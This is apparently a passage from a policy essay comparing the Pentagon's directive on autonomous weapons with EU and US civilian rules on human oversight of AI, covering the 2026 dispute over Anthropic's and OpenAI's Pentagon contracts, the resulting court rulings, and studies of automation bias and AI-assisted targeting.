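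The first three rows are close, but the similarity between "capabilities and limitations" and "capacities and limitations" is weak evidence of copying, because the phrase is common in engineering manuals and the rest of the wording differs. Article 14 also fails the other parts of the test, since it does not cite the directive and no known drafter worked on both, so it is classed as parallel.

Neither rule sets a fixed standard, either. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is about as open-ended as the Directive's "appropriate". The EU's negotiators loosened the text. The Commission's proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system, while the final Act requires them to "properly understand" it. The Pentagon made a similar change in 2023, when it replaced "ensure" with "sufficient confidence".

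Article 14 and the directive differ mainly in when people have to act. Article 14 requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Under the directive, a commander can exercise all the necessary judgment before launch and then have no further contact with the weapon. A bank that thoroughly examined its credit-scoring software, switched it on and never looked at it again would break the European rule. A fire-and-forget missile, which raises no problem under the directive, could hardly meet a requirement for a stop button, unless lawyers relied on the qualification that overseers' abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

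The European drafters also went further on automation bias, at least on paper. The Pentagon directive addresses it only indirectly, through training and displays, while Article 14 names it and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But Article 14 places the duty on the product's design, requiring the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware of the bias. A warning in the manual might be enough.

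The two-person rule is the closest either text comes to requiring a human decision on every case. If a camera system matches a passer-by with a face on a list, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have confirmed it separately. The negotiators then allowed EU or national law to lift the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The authorities in these areas are the most likely to use such cameras, and they can arrest or deport someone based on a match. The directive's waiver for urgent military need raises the same worry that the check will be dropped under pressure, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can grant it without the public lawmaking that a national exemption requires.

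The directive has a stronger approval process than the Act, since any of its senior reviewers can refuse to sign. Under the Act, providers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, and no senior official has to sign the result. The Act partly makes up for this with fines and market inspectors, who can act against a company after its product is on sale.

*Recital 73*, the preamble passage that explains Article 14 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), says that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. The 2012 text lacks this idea. The Geneva draft on weapons later included a similar limit on a weapon's changes to its own mission. Civilian law may have influenced the weapons talks, but the idea is obvious enough that it is safer to assume the two developed in parallel.

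People who have to comply with Article 14 look for help in data protection law rather than in military practice. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy profession's main association, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests taking cues from the GDPR. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also mentions the GDPR as a possible source of inspiration. According to the paper, it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised automation bias or understood a system's limits well enough. An inspector with only the text of Article 14 would have trouble failing anyone, and critics usually make the same complaint about the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

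### Military exclusion and the new start dates

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Commission had excluded purely military systems from the beginning. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* dates the final wording, which also covers national security, to the last stage of the negotiations. *Recital 24*, a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, explains the exclusion by reference to the EU treaties and the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

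The word "exclusively" matters for products with several customers. Image-recognition software that a company sells only to an army falls outside the Act, but if the company also sells it to a city's police force, the Act covers the police use. The same program could then need a stop button and trained overseers in a police control room but have to meet only military rules in the field. The Act therefore sets no standard of human judgment for European armies, and those in NATO rely on the alliance's principles and their own policies.

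Article 14 also does not yet apply to anyone in practice. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

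The amending law did not change the wording of Article 14, but it may narrow where the article applies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the new law, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which duties to limit for regulated products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. Human oversight is one of the duties it may limit. In the meantime, data protection law remains the binding European rule on human involvement in most automated decisions, as it was before Article 14 was drafted.

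### The off switch in American rules

The Pentagon's influence on civilian AI rules is easiest to show in Washington, where it came through the five AI principles the Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. One of them requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, covers civilian agencies' use of AI and excludes defence and national security systems. It directs agencies to keep mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI that produces results inconsistent with its intended use. The order cites the Pentagon's principles as an earlier example of guidelines for AI use.

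This clause counts as borrowed because it meets two parts of the test, distinctive wording and a citation. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation. One of its recommended practices repeats the executive order's three verbs. The Defense Innovation Board wrote the original with a view to machines that might escalate a war by accident, and a hospital that follows NIST's guide now applies a version of it to diagnostic software.

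The NIST framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and set out who does what when people and AI work together. An appendix describes arrangements from fully manual to fully autonomous and discusses how human biases affect them. NIST wrote the framework on instructions from Congress, through public workshops and drafts, and took its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from international standards. The oversight provisions contain nothing as specific as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", so they seem to have developed in parallel with the directive rather than from it.

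In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which bound federal agencies but did not cover national security systems. Agencies had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional "human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Where a person could not step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe to limit the harm. Agencies also had to train operators to deal with problems such as automation bias. Where practicable, they had to give people harmed by an AI-assisted decision a way to have a person reconsider it.

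The fail-safe clause addresses a difficulty that a ship's missile defences also raise, but it had closer precedents in civilian policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order commissioning the memorandum directed the budget office to draw on the NIST framework and the White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which calls for human alternatives and fallbacks.

The memorandum's definition of AI that affects people's rights covers decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect". Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect someone, and several American states had already used similar wording in their privacy laws. The shared wording is distinctive enough to suggest that the budget office borrowed it from data protection law, perhaps directly from the state laws. The definition therefore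 seems to owe nothing to the Pentagon, apart from whatever came through NIST.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up agencies' use of AI. The new memorandum merged rights-affecting and safety-affecting AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, and dropped the requirement to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable. Although the administration was removing much of its predecessor's AI policy, it kept the requirements for human oversight, intervention and accountability, a fail-safe, operator training and a way to appeal, so it evidently did not regard them as obstacles.

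M-25-21 may now matter to the Pentagon too, because NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems that has to stay close to the civilian rules. If officials model it on M-25-21, the military's general AI policy could take its language on human oversight from a civilian memorandum whose wording comes more from privacy law than from the directive.

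## The directive in AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon

A Pentagon contract with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cites the directive by number and date. OpenAI published the clause in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a statement posted on 28 February. A day earlier, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it had the same two red lines, but the companies differed over how to write them down and who would enforce them.

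### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", and the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk.

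The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026. He told the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

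A contract that allows "any lawful use" rules out very little when it comes to autonomous weapons. The directive is Department policy, not law, and American officials hold that the law of war does not separately regulate how much of a decision a person must make. The main limit on how a weapon uses AI to choose targets under such a contract is therefore the directive, which the Department can rewrite.

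The same strategy may also weaken the directive by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". The strategy lists testing and certification among things that slow the military down. The directive's testing rules are non-statutory, so on a literal reading the board could waive them. No public evidence shows that it has.

### Anthropic's two conditions

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive defended the two exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too, though he objected that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for them. He had offered to work with the Department on making the models more reliable, but it had not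 accepted.

Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. The directive also describes autonomous weapons as choosing and attacking targets on their own, but it doesn't require that humans be entirely out of the loop, so Amodei's definition is narrower. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop it, is autonomous under the directive but probably not fully autonomous under Amodei's definition.

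The reliability argument also fits the directive's testing rules quite well. If a model's maker says the model cannot do the job, testers ought to find the same, so for now honest testing and Anthropic's ban would probably lead to the same result. The results could differ later, because a weapon that passed its tests could go ahead under the directive, while Anthropic's ban would stand until the company agreed to lift it.

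Amodei argued that surveillance could be lawful and still be unacceptable, because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life. He did not make the same argument about weapons, but it would be at least as strong there, because the Department can change its weapons policy without a vote in Congress.

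The weakest part of Anthropic's position was its handling of exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 the company's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Such a call to a supplier would be hard to fit into the directive, which leaves judgment over force to commanders and operators. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned one operation, but the company had confirmed that it did not object to it.

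### The deadline and the rival agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

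The Department sent revised contract language before the deadline. Anthropic said the revision made "virtually no progress" on either condition, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune reported that on the same day, more than 100 Google employees asked their company's chief scientist for similar limits on military use of its models.

Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline passed. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

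OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Department to offer its terms to every AI company. In an internal memo that leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Anthropic later published an apology for the memo.

The two sets of terms compare as follows.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
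| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, under wording added on 2 March |
| Where the model runs | On systems belonging to the Department and its contractors | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| What the company can see | Neither the military's prompts nor the risk scores that the software assigns them | Its own classifiers check how the military uses the model, and cleared staff take part |

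### What the OpenAI clause forbids

The clause allows the Department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" when a law, a regulation or the Department's own policy "requires human control". They also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. The sentence that cites the directive deals only with testing.

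The clause's limit on weapons applies only if some rule requires human control, and such a rule is hard to find. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has no general requirement of human control. The Department has deliberately avoided adopting that term, and American diplomats have long opposed it as a standard.

The word "control" does appear in the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, whose operators must keep control over the choice of targets. But a weapon that doesn't meet this definition is classed as autonomous, which isn't forbidden but requires senior approval unless the weapon is exempt.

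If the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI model to direct drones that hunt enemy vehicles without an operator choosing the targets, the weapon would first need senior approval. After that, the directive would not require human control over the drones' attacks, and the clause would not prevent the model from directing the drones. The Pentagon would not need senior approval if the model ran a supervised defence against missiles on a crewed ship.

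The clause does exclude a few uses. The clearest example of a policy requiring human control is the Pentagon's promise, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a person in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model also should not choose targets for a weapon that the Department has classed as semi-autonomous, because a person is supposed to have chosen them. The passage on high-stakes decisions would presumably prevent the model from giving the senior officials' approval on their behalf. These limits are useful, but the Department's own rules already impose all of them.

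The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a model proposes targets and an operator approves each one, the model is arguably not directing the weapon independently, even if the operator just presses the button reflexively, as American diplomats warned in Geneva.

On 2 March, after the agreement had drawn attention, OpenAI and the Department added wording on surveillance. It refers to existing law but also explicitly prohibits the Department from deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI and the Department did not change the sentence on weapons.

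### What the cloud does and does not prevent

OpenAI has responded to these doubts by saying that the clause is only one of several safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help oversee the work. The company is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, because that would require running them on a device in the field.

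This argument works well for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. A model in a distant data centre cannot guide the drone once the link is gone, and even without jamming, delays on the link would be a problem. But the directive's definition covers the whole system, wherever its computer is. A model in the cloud could select targets and send their coordinates to ordinary missiles. The cloud-only rule therefore makes autonomous weapons less practical but does not rule them out.

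The filters probably matter more. OpenAI says that it can check for itself whether the Department is crossing its red lines and can update the software it uses to check. The court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. So OpenAI has a reasonable case that its red lines are easier to enforce, even though Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is much broader on paper.

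OpenAI's oversight is still only as strict as the rule its staff apply. An engineer who saw the model choosing targets for an approved autonomous weapon would have no obvious breach of the clause to report. OpenAI could instead use its filters to enforce its stated red line, which rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. The Department would then have a supplier refusing a lawful use, which was its complaint against Anthropic.

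### What a dated citation fixes

The clause cites the version of the directive "dtd 25 January 2023". OpenAI says that because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", the Department must follow those versions when it uses OpenAI's systems, even if the laws and policies later change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed this claim within days in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive.

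The claim is strongest for testing. Government contracts often cite dated rules, and the cited version normally applies until the parties amend the contract. If the Department cut the testing rules from the directive, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 rules still covered its models. The contrary argument is that the date only identifies the document. Pentagon issuances cite one another by date, as the 2012 directive did, and officials don't usually treat those citations as promises never to change the documents.

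The ban on directing weapons does not specify which version of the policy applies. It covers cases where policy "requires" human control, which most naturally means the policy in force when the military uses the model. On that reading, a new directive that removed a requirement would narrow the ban, and a stricter one would widen it. OpenAI's published explanation is not part of the clause, but it could matter in a dispute as evidence of how the company understands the contract. OpenAI published only what it called the relevant language, and other terms of the contract may settle which version applies.

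The contract also requires testing to "ensure" that systems perform as intended, while the 2023 directive requires only "sufficient confidence". The contract may therefore be stricter than the directive, unless "per" the directive means that the directive's standard applies.

The 2023 version of the directive lets officials approve autonomous weapons and waive the senior review in urgent cases. Even if OpenAI's contract locked in that version word for word, it would preserve the testing requirements and some of the procedure but would not guarantee that a person controls an attack.

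No replacement for the 2023 text was public by early December, so the choice between these readings has not yet made a practical difference.

### Who should set the limits

The Department holds that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company". Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier wrote its own conditions, commanders would also have to remember which software they could use for which mission.

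Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the argument more moderately for a think tank aligned with the administration. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the Department faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Department in one of the court cases. The other side's supporters included former service secretaries, retired officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity.

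Anthropic agreed with much of this. Amodei wrote that the Department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it switch. The company said its exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave it no role in particular operations. The California judge also said the Department was free to choose its supplier. The legal dispute was about whether the Department could also punish a supplier for insisting on its own terms.

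The Department's argument from democracy is weaker when applied to the directive. Congress did not write it, the Department can waive parts of it, and officials decline to discuss how they apply it. Voters have little information to judge whether the Department follows its own rules. This helps explain why a supplier might want a limit that the customer cannot change alone, though it doesn't make Anthropic a better judge of war.

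### The rulings of August and September

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair procedure. The government had based its case on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lawfare's report on a hearing in July describes the government's concern that Claude might contain undisclosed guardrails.

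The law in that case defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's instructions for applying it, issued in the same month as the 2012 directive, referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company with a published usage policy does not fit that description well.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the limited financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply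 Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

The two judges in the majority held that the 2018 law does not require bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic, explains that, on their reading, to "manipulate" a system can simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant saboteurs who act by deception. She warned that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department found unreasonable would now count as a risk.

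The two rulings conflict less than they seem, because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court's decision leaves Anthropic excluded under the 2018 law, whatever happens in California. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November.

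If Henderson is right about the consequences, OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic was. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or alter a model it had delivered, while OpenAI runs the filters and can change them. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the Department broke the terms. The Department accepted this arrangement and has so far had no reason to complain. But if the two ever disagreed about when policy "requires human control", OpenAI would be arguing with a customer that writes the policy and can exclude it from defence work.

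## How the idea was misread and narrowed

OpenAI's clause bars its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". This sounds strict to the many people, including officers who work with these weapons, who mistakenly believe that American policy already contains such a requirement. Even people who know the policy's text better have tended to reduce the standard from a set of duties covering a weapon's whole life to one person who approves an output at the end and is the easiest to blame when it is wrong.

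### The rule that people think exists

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who ran the capabilities and requirements division of the Pentagon's joint office for defence against drones, said that under existing policy "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said a person had to authorise the attack at some point. Gregory Allen quoted the remark in a 2022 analysis for CSIS and called Pelini "simply wrong".

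A supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a base is autonomous, but the directive exempts it from senior review. An officer who writes the requirements for such guns and mistakenly thinks the policy forbids automatic fire may never ask a company to build one.

Allen's other example is weaker. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against a person. But he presented this as his own line and called it "well within our current policies", which was accurate, since an officer can follow a stricter rule than the Department's. The error came from Breaking Defense, which reported his line as "official Defense Department policy".

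Carter's remark that a person would always be involved in using lethal force, and the Defense Department's reply to Senator Gallego about an operator in the loop, give the same impression. Both come close to describing actual practice, because a person chooses the target with most American weapons. But neither is true of a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and the Department could abandon the practice without changing the directive.

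The practice of having people approve targets probably explains much of the misreading, since an officer who has seen nothing else will easily assume that policy requires it. Allen wrote that "human in the loop" never appears in Department policy. That was true at the time, but later in 2022 the Nuclear Posture Review used the phrase for decisions on nuclear weapons, so a reader can now find it in a Pentagon document and mistake it for the general rule.

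The imagined rule, that a person must press the button, is stricter than the real one in one way, since it would ban the automatic defences of ships and bases. It is also much looser, because it would allow a person to fire an untested weapon with an unreadable display.

### From a whole process to one person

Under the directive, judgment belongs to many people at different times, from the engineers who design the weapon to the commander who decides where to use it. The phrase "human in the loop" covers only whoever is present at the moment of decision. "Humans in the Loop", a 2023 law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, defines a human in the loop as someone involved in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. On this definition, a captain who switches on a ship's automatic defences is outside the loop for every shot that follows, although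 the directive relies most on the captain's decision.

The three law professors think lawmakers add a human in the loop too casually, because they assume that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A mixed system also has failures of its own, for example when the machine hands over a problem too late for anyone to solve it.

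They propose making lawmakers decide what the person is for. They list nine possible jobs, including correcting errors, giving reasons to the people affected, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. These jobs need different powers, which a rule that only requires a human doesn't provide. For example, someone who is supposed to catch errors needs time and a separate source of information, while someone who is supposed to slow things down mainly needs permission to be slow.

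Civilian government has many rules of that kind. Ben Green surveyed 41 of them in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some ban decisions that rest "solely" on a machine, others require that officials be free to depart from its advice, and others call for "meaningful" human input. Green found that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence is against this assumption. The rules also give agencies a "false sense of security" about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

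Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to win public approval, before using it. This is quite close in structure to the directive's senior review, which also requires evidence first and then a decision by someone accountable. The main difference is that Green wants the decision made in public, while the Pentagon will not name the weapons it has reviewed.

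The narrower idea has advantages. An auditor can more easily check whether a person approved each strike than whether the level of judgment was "appropriate". Requiring approval also sets a minimum, which the directive's phrase does not. The problem comes when approval replaces everything else. When Gallego raised worries about rushed safeguards, the official pointed to an operator in the loop, which did not address those worries.

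### The moral crumple zone

The European ethics advisers who worried about "moral crumple zones" were using a phrase that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed at length in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the person in it can end up absorbing the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what it did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

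One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation, and much of the early blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at cruising altitude, stalled the aircraft.

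Elish does not deny that people made real errors in both cases, but she argues that the design made those errors likely. The designers had given the routine work to the machine and left people to handle rare emergencies, though doing the routine work would have been the best training for those emergencies. The person's mistake was then the last step before the accident, where it was easiest to see.

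A criminal case in Arizona is an extreme example of this. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had set the car not to brake hard by itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was plainly at fault, but the arrangement was also to blame because it depended on one bored person staying alert for hours.

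The directive is better than many of its paraphrases because it gives responsibility to everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon. Blame falls on one person only when people read the standard as a rule about the last person involved.

### Whether checking works

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as they do when approving a target. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains.

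The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, but when the AI did, adding a person made the results worse, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them are old. They also mostly measured average accuracy, whereas a military wants a human checker mainly to catch rare, terrible mistakes. A checker could do that and be worth having even if average accuracy fell.

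Horowitz, who led the directive's 2023 revision, has also studied the problem as an academic. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

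People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

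The advice was sometimes correct, so changing an answer was not always an error, and these figures measure willingness to defer rather than bias itself. The fall at the top of the curve is based on only 25 of the 9,000 participants, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The participants were also members of the public, who don't make decisions about shooting down aircraft.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds in which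 the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex and background, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

This is the best evidence that trained people can oversee a machine. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they had heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between well-tested and half-tested advisers. A testing record therefore seems to help operators who have learned what it means, which supports the directive's approach of combining tests with training.

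It is less clear that training caused the difference. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what they would get by guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but people who can do a task differ in many ways from people who can't. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared between them. Samotin works at the academy, and Horowitz has a professional interest in the idea that trained judgment works. These concerns don't make the numbers wrong, but a test by researchers with less at stake would be welcome.

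Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who were right the first time and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues counted a person as following the advice only if the person changed an answer, and the number of trials roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice.

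Distrusting an automated system can also lead to deaths. In the Vincennes disaster, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made the opposite mistake and trusted an incorrect identification.

Training does not guarantee that people will catch an AI system's errors. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. The sample was small, and the model is now outdated. But better models may not make checking easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that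 found people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Together, the experiments suggest that checking helps when the checker can do the task well alone, has independent evidence, and knows how reliable the machine has been in tests. Participants in the aircraft experiments had only a few seconds, but they could see the aircraft for themselves, and in the easier rounds they had all the information they needed to find the answer. An officer approving a target may have less to go on, seeing only what the software displays.

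### Software that proposes targets

The best-known American program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and ranks ways to attack them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude search and summarise documents within the system. Personnel can plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen, and a person approves each one.

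AI has made military operations much faster. Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Speed also protected American crews, because warnings about threats reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

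There is much less evidence that the software makes attacks more accurate. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but if the gap persists, Vaccaro's results suggest that a human who actually checks its output should improve accuracy a lot. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

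The directive's testing rules and senior review do not apply to Maven because it only proposes targets. The most visible safeguard is the person who approves the strike, so the narrow version of the idea has become the one used in practice.

That person may have little time to review a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes officers as "supposedly" reviewing every target before a strike order, but many analysts think that shrinking review times raise the risk of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made the same point to Newsweek (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), and added that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can cause outsized problems.

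Approval time is only one thing to watch. Early reports about Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants, said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect, and that the way Lavender was used reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important human judgment was setting the confidence threshold, long before operators saw any names.

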